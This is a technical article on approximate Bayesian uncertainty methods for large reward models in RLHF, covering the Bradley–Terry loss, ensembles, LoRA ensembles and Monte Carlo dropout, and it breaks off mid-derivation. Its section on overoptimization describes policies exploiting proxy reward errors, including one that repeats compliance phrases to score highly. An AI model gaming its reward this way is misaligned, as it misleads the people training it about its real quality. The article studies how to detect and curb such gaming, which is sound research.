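# Scalable Approximate Bayesian Methods for Billion-Parameter Reward Models

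## Reward models, their errors and what uncertainty would add

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique used to train language models such as ChatGPT. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of a limited number of responses, then scores the far larger number that the language model produces during training.

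A reward model gives each response a score but no estimate of how wrong that score could be, even when the response is unlike anything in the training data. Approximate Bayesian methods try to supply this estimate. They treat the model's parameters as uncertain, estimate how much uncertainty remains given the data, and carry it over to the reward, so that training can give less weight to unreliable scores. The exact calculation is infeasible for billions of parameters, so most work on the subject is about which approximations are accurate enough to be useful.

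### From a response to a number

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard design. The backbone, a large pretrained transformer (the architecture behind current language models), reads the prompt and the response together. Its output at the last token is a vector, the embedding. A small linear layer, the head, turns the embedding into the reward. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $z$ for the embedding and $w$ for the weights of the head,

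$$r(x,y) = w^\top z(x,y).$$

In a model with 8 billion parameters, the embedding typically has 4,096 entries, so the head has about four thousand weights and the backbone has the rest.

The training data are pairs. A rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. To get from picks to numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into

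$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A lead of 1 in reward means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the observed choices as likely as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13.

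Only the difference between two rewards enters this loss, and both rewards belong to the same prompt. So one can add any constant $c(x)$ to all the rewards for a prompt, a different constant for each prompt if one likes, and the loss stays exactly where it was:

$$[r(x,y_c)+c(x)] - [r(x,y_r)+c(x)] = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. The head in Lambert's sample code includes a constant term, but the loss has zero gradient with respect to it.

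Disagreement between two reward models can be a misleading measure of uncertainty, because preference data determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Suppose one model scores a pair of responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 6 and 5. Both give the first response a 73% chance of winning, yet their rewards for each response differ by 5. For this reason, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of several uncertainty methods from a group at ETH Zurich, adds a term to the loss that pulls rewards towards zero. It notes that practitioners often overlook this step.

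### Two ways of using the reward

Best-of-n sampling, the simpler use of a reward model, leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model, now called the policy, writes responses, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional value network to predict the policy's expected reward, and reinforces responses whose rewards exceed the prediction. *DéjàQ* (2026) explains that group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value network and instead samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group. Because GRPO and best-of-n sampling both compare responses to the same prompt, adding a constant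 to all of that prompt's rewards affects neither method.

With either algorithm, developers often add a KL penalty. The quantity they maximize is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy it started from, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities of the first have moved from those of the second. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Best-of-n sampling moves the distribution of responses too, and the usual formula for how far is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 3.6 for n = 100. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, point out that later work showed this to be only an upper bound.

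### How much scalar reward models still matter

Most methods for reward uncertainty assume a reward model like the one just described, with a head that outputs one scalar. As of 2026, we can no longer safely assume that developers train the largest models with this kind of reward model.

Rewards now come from several sources. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer against a known solution or a set of tests. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that a language model checks one at a time before combining the results into a score. A generative reward model is a language model that reasons in text about a response before giving a verdict. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, argue that most tasks lack the rule-based rewards available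 for mathematics and code, so their rewards have to be learned. Whether a scalar model should provide those learned rewards is still an open question.

For its V4 model family, which reaches 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek used simple verifiers on tasks that were easy to check. On other tasks, it replaced scalar reward models with a rubric-guided generative reward model, with the policy network itself acting as the judge (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The developers of Step 3.5 Flash also chose a generative reward model for tasks that no program can check. It compares each response with a fixed reference response, and its training loss is a log-sigmoid similar to the Bradley–Terry loss used for scalar reward models (*Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026).

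Lambert's account is more conservative. In the September 2026 edition of his book, he writes that most preference tuning still uses Bradley–Terry models, though RLHF has become one component of post-training among several. Both accounts could be right if scalar models have lost ground mainly at the frontier. They would persist elsewhere partly because generative judges need many GPUs. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) notes that a generative judge makes scoring a third GPU-intensive stage, alongside writing the responses and updating the policy. The improvement can also be small. In the experiments of *RRC* (2026), generative models ranked responses much better than scalar models trained on the same data, but most of that advantage disappeared when their outputs were used as scores in reinforcement learning.

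### Overoptimization

A reward model can be right most of the time and still be a poor thing to maximize. The field's standard picture of this failure comes from experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how true quality changes as optimization against a reward model continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the experiments used a substitute for them.

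"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treats the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true rewards. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher score. A tenth of these comparisons were kept for validation, and the rest were used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy was then optimized against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO, and the gold model scored the results. Since rewards have no natural zero, every model's scores were shifted so that the starting policy averaged 0.

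The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose with it for a while, peaked, and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient in the KL penalty. It controls the decline in gold reward, which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ under best-of-n sampling. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then tested it at n = 60,000, which makes it much more convincing than a formula fitted only to existing data.

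Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they held up better under optimization. More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the starting policy but not the gold reward, on which it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this last result could depend on their settings.

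Yang and colleagues give an example from the far end of the curve. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, a policy that had trained too long kept repeating phrases about ensuring quality, integrity and compliance. This response received a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9.

An obvious weakness of the setup is that the gold model is not a person. Gao and colleagues say that their results leave out any gap between the labels and what people want, and that the results might not transfer from the synthetic setting because reward models resemble one another. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) still uses the design, applying gold evaluation to generative judges. It reports that larger judges produced better policies, but that accuracy on familiar preference data did not by itself predict how useful a judge would be in training.

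### Where the errors come from

Part of the problem comes from selecting the highest-scoring response, which favors responses whose errors raise their scores. Suppose a reward model scores 100 equally good responses to one prompt, each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No score is biased before selection, but the largest of the 100 errors averages about 2.5, and best-of-100 sampling picks the response with that error. Its proxy score is therefore about 2.5 too high on average, though the response is no better than the other 99. With 1,000 responses, the average excess grows to about 3.2.

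Gao and colleagues worked out the case in which true quality varies too. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normal, the expected true advantage of a response is the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

of its apparent advantage. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. That is a discount, and a constant discount cannot make the gold reward go down. Since it did go down, something else had to be at work, and they put most of the decline on a shift in the responses themselves. Optimization pushes the policy towards text that the reward model never saw in training, where its habits stop being valid. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

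Error bars would not help in the example with 100 equal errors, because they would all be the same size and the ranking would not change. Suppose instead that 90 of the responses resemble the training data and have errors with standard deviation 0.5, while the other 10 are unusual and have errors with standard deviation 2. All 100 are still equally good. The best score now averages about 1.2 among the 90 and about 3.1 among the 10, and an unusual response wins about 95% of the time. A developer could correct for this by lowering the scores of the more uncertain responses before choosing, but only if the uncertainty estimate is large where the errors are large. A KL penalty is less selective, because it penalizes distance from the reference policy whether or not the reward model is reliable there.

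### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some errors come from having too little data. The model's resulting lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data themselves, such as disagreement between two raters with different tastes, and it would remain with any amount of data. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, uses these customary terms.

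The probability of a preference does not separate the two. Let $Y$ be 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 otherwise. Its variance splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the reward model. The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. Suppose that every setting of the parameters compatible with the data gives the first response a 50% chance. The variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric, and more labels would teach nothing. Now suppose that half of the compatible settings give 90% and the other half 10%. The average is still 50% and the variance still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic. Here the model does not know which response people prefer, although most people would agree on the answer.

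Addressing overoptimization requires an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A reward model with a second output for the variance of the reward does not provide one, because that output learns from the scatter in the labels and so captures mainly aleatoric noise. *RewardUQ* takes the more common view that the noise is in the rater's choice, where the sigmoid already accounts for it, and that the reward behind the choice is a fixed quantity that the model estimates imperfectly.

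The gold experiments fit this view fairly well. Their labels contained no random noise, and fresh data helped where repeating the same data did not. But the size of the proxy also mattered, and uncertainty about a small network's parameters does not necessarily account for errors caused by its small size.

### Why the calculation has to be approximate

Bayes' rule gives epistemic uncertainty an exact definition. Start with a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over parameter settings before any data, and weight each setting by how well it explains the recorded preferences $D$:

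$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in D} \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

The posterior is a probability distribution over the reward model's parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives a response a reward, and the spread of those rewards under the posterior is the error bar on the reward.

Computing the posterior exactly would mean integrating over every possible setting of billions of parameters, which nobody can do. Assuming the posterior is Gaussian still leaves a covariance matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters. For 8 billion parameters, that is $(8\times10^9)^2 = 6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. At two bytes each, they would take up 128 million terabytes, or half that if symmetric entries were stored only once, while the model's weights fit in 16 gigabytes. A covariance matrix for just the head's 4,096 weights needs fewer than 17 million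 entries.

Five approximations have been the main candidates for getting around this. A deep ensemble trains several complete reward models separately and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty. A LoRA ensemble instead uses the disagreement among several small trainable additions, called low-rank adapters, on one shared, frozen backbone. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of a single network at prediction time and uses the spread of repeated predictions as the uncertainty. The last-layer Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian over the weights of the head alone, narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply and wide where it is nearly flat. An epinet is a small extra network that takes the embedding and a random index as inputs, so a new index gives a different reward for the same response.

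## Ensembles of whole models and of LoRA adapters

The members of an ensemble differ only in arbitrary details of their training, such as the order of the data. The members should agree when the training data determine the reward, but their rewards differ when it depends on those details instead.

### Training several reward models

To build a deep ensemble, a developer makes K copies of the pretrained backbone, gives each copy a new head with random weights, and trains each one separately on the preference data with the Bradley–Terry loss. All K members then score every response. The mean of their scores serves as the reward, and the standard deviation as the uncertainty:

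$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

Suppose five ensemble members score one response 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7, and another 3.9, 0.8, 2.9, 1.2 and 3.2. The second response has the higher mean, 2.4 against 2.0, but its standard deviation is 1.34 against 0.27, so its lead of 0.4 is weak evidence that it is better.

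*RewardUQ* divides by K − 1 when computing the standard deviation, as above, while *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides by K. With five members, dividing by K makes the standard deviation 11% smaller, so a penalty coefficient copied from one paper to another may need rescaling.

*RewardUQ* adds a small coefficient times $(r_k(x,y_c)+r_k(x,y_r))^2$ to each member's loss to keep constant offsets between members from counting as disagreement. Rewards of 6 and 5 for a pair add 121 times that coefficient to the loss, while rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 add nothing.

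Developers have three main ways to make the members of an ensemble differ. The one that takes the least compute is to change the fine-tuning seed, the number that fixes the random weights of the new head and the order of the training data. Most of the reward-model ensembles that *RewardUQ* lists vary only the seed.

Some developers also give each member its own bootstrap sample, a dataset of the original size drawn from the original with replacement. In a dataset of s pairs, the number of times a given pair appears in a sample follows a binomial distribution with s draws and probability 1/s, which approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as s grows. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) uses this to avoid building the datasets. It draws a weight from that Poisson distribution for each example and each member, which also works when data arrive during training. About 37% of the weights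 are 0, so with 60,000 pairs each member learns from only about 38,000, which hurts a reward model that already has too little data.

Ensemble members that differ only in fine-tuning seed or bootstrap sample start from the same backbone weights. According to Zhai and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles from backbones pretrained with different seeds. These backbones learn their representations of text separately, but each needs its own pretraining run.

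### Whether the spread approximates a posterior

Many researchers treat the members of a deep ensemble as samples from the posterior. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) give the usual argument that separately trained networks generally end up in different minima of the loss, each of which explains the data well, so their predictions agree near the training examples and can diverge far from them. Menet and colleagues make a similar case for bootstrapped networks, which they call established frequentist approximations of a Bayesian posterior. On their molecular design benchmarks, they found a nearly perfect correlation between the ensemble's variance and its squared error. However, their ensemble consisted of policies, and they inferred the rewards from the policies' probabilities.

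There is one setting where an ensemble gives the posterior exactly, and it shows what the usual recipe leaves out. Let the reward be linear in the embedding, $w^\top z$, and suppose that the data are noisy rewards $v_i$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, instead of comparisons. The prior on $w$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$ in every direction. Member k minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\big(v_i+\varepsilon_i^{(k)}-w^\top z_i\big)^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\big\|w-w_0^{(k)}\big\|^2}{\tau^2},$$

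where $\varepsilon_i^{(k)}$ is fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and $w_0^{(k)}$ is a fresh draw from the prior. Each member's solution is then an exact sample from the posterior.

The case of a single weight makes this easy to check. With every $z_i = 1$ and both variances equal to 1, the solution is

$$w^{(k)} = \frac{\sum_i \big(v_i+\varepsilon_i^{(k)}\big)+w_0^{(k)}}{n+1}.$$

Across members, the noise contributes $n/(n+1)^2$ to the variance and the starting point contributes $1/(n+1)^2$. Together they make $1/(n+1)$, which is the posterior variance.

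With nine observations, the correct standard deviation is 0.32. An ensemble with the noise but without the random starting points gives 0.30, and one with the starting points but without the noise gives 0.10. With no observations, the correct value is 1, and all of it comes from the starting points. In a real ensemble, bootstrap sampling has the role of the noise, so it creates disagreement where there are data. The starting points have to supply the disagreement in regions without data, which is where an overoptimizing policy moves.

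A deep ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds has neither the noise nor the pull towards each starting point, and its spread depends partly on the optimizer. If the backbone is frozen and each member trains only a linear head, with the same data and the same penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum. Members trained to convergence all reach it, so the spread is zero however few comparisons there were. Training the whole network avoids this collapse because the loss has many minima, but nothing makes the optimizer reach them in proportion to their posterior probability.

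Measurements also cast doubt on the scale. Mühlematter and colleagues fully fine-tuned an ensemble of 16 image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The average gap between the ensemble's confidence and its accuracy was 0.100. Dividing the outputs by 1.6 before computing probabilities made the ensemble less confident and reduced the gap to 0.019. An accurate posterior would not have needed such a large correction.

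A developer can reasonably use the spread of the ensemble members' scores to rank responses by uncertainty, but should set its scale on held-out data. Even then, the spread does not reflect errors that all the members share.

### Several adapters on one backbone

K complete models take K times the memory, which rules out deep ensembles for many developers of large reward models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the members much smaller. It keeps the pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains only an addition to it, the adapter:

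$$h = W_0x + BAx, \qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}}\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d_{\text{in}}}.$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer and $h$ is its output. The matrix $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them to the size of the output. The rank $r$ is small, often 8 or 16. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Many implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant.

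Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is then zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the pretrained one. If both matrices started at zero, neither would change during training, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor.

A LoRA ensemble has K adapters for one frozen backbone. In each adapted layer, member k computes $W_0x_k + B_kA_kx_k$, where $x_k$ is that member's own input to the layer. *RewardUQ* tests eight members with rank 16, each with its own linear head. Every member still needs its own pass through the network, because a change in an early layer alters the input to all later ones. The forward pass given by Zhai and colleagues is misleading because it averages the adapters' outputs inside each layer. This would produce a single reward, but their uncertainty formula requires a separate reward from each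 member.

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, tested the method on the 13-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-13b. They put rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices in each attention layer. Each adapter had 6 million trainable parameters and took up 30 megabytes on disk, compared with 25 gigabytes for the whole model. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, averaging the probabilities from five adapters usually improved both accuracy and calibration over a single adapter. This is good evidence that averaging answers from a LoRA ensemble works at billion-parameter scale, but it does not show whether the standard deviation of a reward is large where the reward is wrong.

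Mühlematter and colleagues worked mostly with image classifiers and applied LoRA to all four matrices of each attention layer. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of 16 adapters reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for 16 fully fine-tuned networks, and its gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.035, compared with 0.100. A single network with LoRA had a gap of only 0.014, so the improvement in calibration seems to have come from training fewer weights rather than from combining several members. On their one language task, classifying the sentiment of movie reviews, the fully fine-tuned ensemble was slightly more accurate.

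When they trained the backbone together with four adapters instead of freezing it, accuracy on iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs, fell from 49.3% to 44.0% and the calibration gap grew from 0.045 to 0.249. They attribute this to changes in the shared weights overwhelming the adapters, so that the members behave like one network. Menet and colleagues do train the shared weights, with adapters only on the final layer, but they use separate learning rates for the shared and individual parts to keep the members diverse.

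Averaging the weights of several trained models, as in weight-averaged reward models (WARM), produces one model that needs only one forward pass. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) similarly merges several LoRA adapters into a single matrix without using extra memory or time. Unlike an ensemble, a merged model gives only one reward for each response, so there is no spread to use as an uncertainty estimate.

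### Why the adapters tend to agree

Zhai and colleagues found that an ordinary LoRA ensemble of reward models gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and suspected its members were too similar. They note that Gleave and Irving, and Eisenstein and colleagues, had seen the same problem in other ensembles of fine-tuned language models.

The similarity begins with the zeros in $B$. Before training, all the members have the same backbone and differ only in their heads. Training then moves them a fairly short distance. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) relies on earlier evidence that adapters usually keep a model close enough to its pretrained weights for a linear approximation to be accurate. Applied to a reward, and with the differences between heads left aside, the approximation is

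$$r_k(x,y) \approx r_0(x,y) + g(x,y)^\top \Delta\theta_k,$$

where $r_0$ is the reward before training, $g$ is its gradient with respect to the backbone's weights, and $\Delta\theta_k$ is the change that adapter k makes to those weights. All the members have the same $r_0$ and the same $g$. Their disagreement is therefore

$$u^2 \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g,$$

with $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the changes across members. If the same training data push every member in much the same direction, $\Sigma$ is small.

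The random matrices $A_k$ do add some variety. Write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix. After one step of ordinary gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the adapter's contribution to that matrix is

$$B_kA_k = -\eta\, G A_k^\top A_k.$$

The factor $A_k^\top A_k$ differs between members and limits each member's change to $r$ directions of the input, but its average over random draws of $A_k$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. On average, each member therefore takes a scaled version of the full fine-tuning step $-\eta G$, and the random matrix only perturbs that step.

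Under this approximation, the ensemble can severely underestimate uncertainty for responses unlike the training data. If a response depends on directions in weight space that no training pair has changed, $g^\top\Delta\theta_k$ is close to zero for every member, so all of them return roughly $r_0$. Differences between the random heads reduce this problem, but those heads still receive nearly the same embedding.

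Results differ on whether LoRA members agree with each other more than fully fine-tuned ones do. Mühlematter and colleagues found that LoRA members agreed less on photographs of skin lesions. Their fully fine-tuned networks stayed close to the pretrained weights, while the adapters added new directions that were nearly orthogonal between members. In *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of mapping agricultural land from images, adapters were less diverse than full-rank members under plain training. Cosine learning-rate decay made the adapters more diverse and the full-rank members less diverse. Adding random image augmentation brought the adapters close to the full-rank ensemble, and they exceeded it on one measure.

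The size of the initial random numbers may explain part of the conflict. In most of their experiments, Mühlematter and colleagues drew $A$ from a standard distribution and made its range ten times wider than usual. They also varied this factor, the gain, in ensembles of eight. They scored diversity as one minus the average correlation between the members' value-projection matrices:

| Gain | Diversity score | Accuracy |
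|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 85.4% |
| 4 | 0.048 | 86.0% |
| 8 | 0.117 | 87.7% |
| 20 | 0.304 | 88.2% |
| 40 | 0.511 | 88.2% |

At the ordinary setting, the members were almost identical by this measure, which fits what Zhai and colleagues saw. A larger gain is easy to try, but the evidence for it comes from image classifiers with far fewer than a billion parameters. On CIFAR-100, calibration was best at gains of 5 to 10 and worse at 30.

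The order of the training data matters too. On one set of questions, Wang and colleagues varied either the initial adapter or the data order and kept the other fixed. Varying either one was enough for the ensemble to help, but data order contributed more, whereas in networks that start from random weights, the initial weights usually matter most. They recommend varying both. They also found that a strong KL penalty towards the pretrained model, or very early stopping, could remove the benefit of the ensemble, since each keeps all the members near the same point.

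### Holding members near different starting points

The linear example suggests a remedy, which is to tie each member to its own random starting point. The loss in *RewardUQ* does this by adding

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\,\big\|\theta_k-\theta_k^{\text{init}}\big\|^2$$

for every member, where $\theta_k$ contains the member's d trainable parameters and $\theta_k^{\text{init}}$ their random initial values. Where the preference data say little about a parameter, this term keeps it near its starting value, which differs between members. Where there are plenty of data, the preference loss outweighs the term and the members can converge.

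This works better for small random networks than for LoRA adapters. With the usual initialization, the term pulls each $A_k$ toward a different random matrix but every $B_k$ toward zero, which returns all the members to the same pretrained backbone. Only $A_k$ and the heads are pulled toward different values, and $A_k$ has no effect on the reward while $B_k$ is zero. To get real diversity from this term, a developer would also have to initialize $B_k$ randomly, and then the members would no longer start as copies of the pretrained model.

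There is little direct evidence on how much the term helps adapters. *RewardUQ* searched over $\lambda$ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for LoRA ensembles but did not try zero, so it does not compare them with an ensemble that lacks the term.

### The nuclear-norm term

Zhai and colleagues add a term that directly favors differences between the adapters. For each adapted weight matrix, they stack the members' $A$ matrices on top of one another:

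$$\mathbf{A} = \begin{bmatrix} A_1\\ \vdots\\ A_K\end{bmatrix} \in \mathbb{R}^{Kr\times d_{\text{in}}}.$$

The stack has rank at most $r$ if all the members have the same $A$, and rank $Kr$ if no row is a linear combination of the others. This rank would be useless as a training target for diversity because it jumps between whole numbers and gives no gradient. Randomly initialized matrices also almost surely start with full rank, even when their rows are nearly parallel.

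The singular values $s_1,\dots,s_{Kr}$ of the stack contain more information, because they measure how far it extends in each of its principal directions. The rank only counts how many of them are above zero. The nuclear norm, $\|\mathbf{A}\|_* = \sum_i s_i$, adds them up, so it responds to gradual changes. By itself it would grow whenever the entries of $\mathbf{A}$ grew, so Zhai and colleagues divide it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries:

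$$R(\mathbf{A}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{A}\|_*}{\|\mathbf{A}\|_F} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}.$$

Multiplying all the entries by a constant no longer changes the ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it lies between 1 and $\sqrt{Kr}$. It reaches the upper limit when all the singular values are equal, meaning the rows are orthogonal and have the same length.

Take two rank-1 adapters whose $A$ matrices are single rows of length 1, with cosine c between them. The singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$, so

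$$R = \frac{\sqrt{1+c}+\sqrt{1-c}}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Identical rows give 1, rows with a cosine of 0.9 give 1.20, and orthogonal rows give 1.41. The rank would already be 2 at a cosine of 0.999.

With M adapted weight matrices, the loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)} \log\sigma\big(\bar r(x,y_c)-\bar r(x,y_r)\big) - \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R\big(\mathbf{A}^{(m)}\big).$$

Both terms have plus signs in the paper, which would be correct only for a quantity to be maximized. Computing the nuclear norm requires a singular value decomposition of each stack, which Zhai and colleagues acknowledge slows training.

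However, different $A$ matrices do not guarantee different rewards. The reward depends on the product $B_kA_k$, and $A_k$ can point in directions that rarely occur in the layer's inputs. The term could reach its maximum while the members still agreed on every response.

Another difficulty is that the preference loss contains only the mean reward $\bar r$. Suppose two members give the chosen response leads of 5 and −1. Their mean lead is 2, so the loss is the same as if both had given 2, although one member prefers the rejected response. More generally, adding any function to one member's reward and subtracting it from another's leaves the preference loss unchanged. The members are then not separate explanations of the data, so their spread is harder to interpret as a posterior. *RewardUQ* avoids this by computing each member's preference loss separately and averaging the losses.

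The reported benefits are modest. With five adapters on Llama2-7B, the term raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 71.0% to 72.0%. On a smaller model with about 350 million parameters, accuracy stayed at 69.7%. A more relevant test tracked the uncertainty as a policy moved away from its starting point. Without the term, the uncertainty rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50, after which it barely distinguished good responses from those of an overoptimized policy. With the term, it kept rising gradually. Zhai and colleagues then used this ensemble to penalize rewards during reinforcement learning.

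### How many members

The standard deviation of a few rewards is itself a noisy estimate. If the members' rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, the relative error of the estimated variance is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. Taking the square root of a quantity roughly halves its relative error, so for the standard deviation the error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}.$$

The error is 35% for an ensemble of K = 5 members, 16% for K = 20 and 7% for K = 100. Halving it takes about four times as many members.

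With five members and a true standard deviation of 1, the estimated standard deviation falls between 0.35 and 1.67 in 95% of cases and below 0.52 in 10%. This error matters when a developer subtracts the estimated uncertainty from the reward and picks the response with the highest result, because the selection favors responses whose uncertainty came out too low by chance. The problem is smaller among similar responses because the same members score all of them, so the estimates tend to be too high or too low together.

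Estimating the mean prediction takes fewer ensemble members than estimating the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues trained 20 adapters and tested ensembles of different sizes drawn from them. Accuracy and calibration improved with every increase in size, but by less each time. Both measures depend on the averaged prediction, so an ensemble that seems large enough by these measures may still be too small to estimate the standard deviation reliably.

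Most published LoRA ensembles are small. Wang and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues mainly used five members, *RewardUQ* used eight, and Mühlematter and colleagues used up to 16. The corresponding sampling errors in the estimated standard deviation are 35%, 27% and 18%. Five members are enough to flag a response on which the rewards differ widely, but not to reliably rank two responses whose true spreads differ by a quarter. Adding members reduces only this sampling error, so if the adapters are too similar, even a hundred of them will give a standard deviation that is too small.

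## Monte Carlo dropout

An ensemble needs several sets of trained weights, while Monte Carlo dropout gets its spread of rewards from just one.

### The procedure

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, the software draws a random mask with a zero or a one for every unit in a layer, and switches off the units that get a zero. The dropout rate δ is the probability of a zero. Most software also divides the outputs of the remaining units by 1 − δ, so that the expected input to the next layer stays the same. Because any unit can be switched off, the network learns not to depend on a few of them.

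Monte Carlo dropout keeps applying dropout masks after training, when they are normally turned off. The developer draws K masks, runs the reward model once with each, and gets K rewards for the response. The formulas for their mean and standard deviation are the same as for an ensemble of K members, and the standard deviation has the same sampling error. Unlike the size of an ensemble, K can change after training, although each additional mask requires another full pass if dropout is applied throughout the network.

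Two responses being compared should get the same masks, because each mask represents one setting of the parameters. Suppose the responses score 3.0 and 2.5 under one mask, and 2.0 and 1.5 under another. The first leads by 0.5 both times, so the difference does not vary between the masks. If each response had its own mask, the lead could be 1.5 or −0.5. Standard software draws a separate mask for every item in a batch, so a developer has to override this default to share masks between responses.

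### Dropout as variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that ordinary dropout training already does this. In their family, each weight matrix is a fixed matrix with randomly chosen columns set to zero:

$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(b_i), \qquad b_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-\delta_i).$$

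Training chooses the matrices $M_i$. Let $q$ be the resulting distribution over all the weights $\theta$. Minimizing the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior is the same as minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

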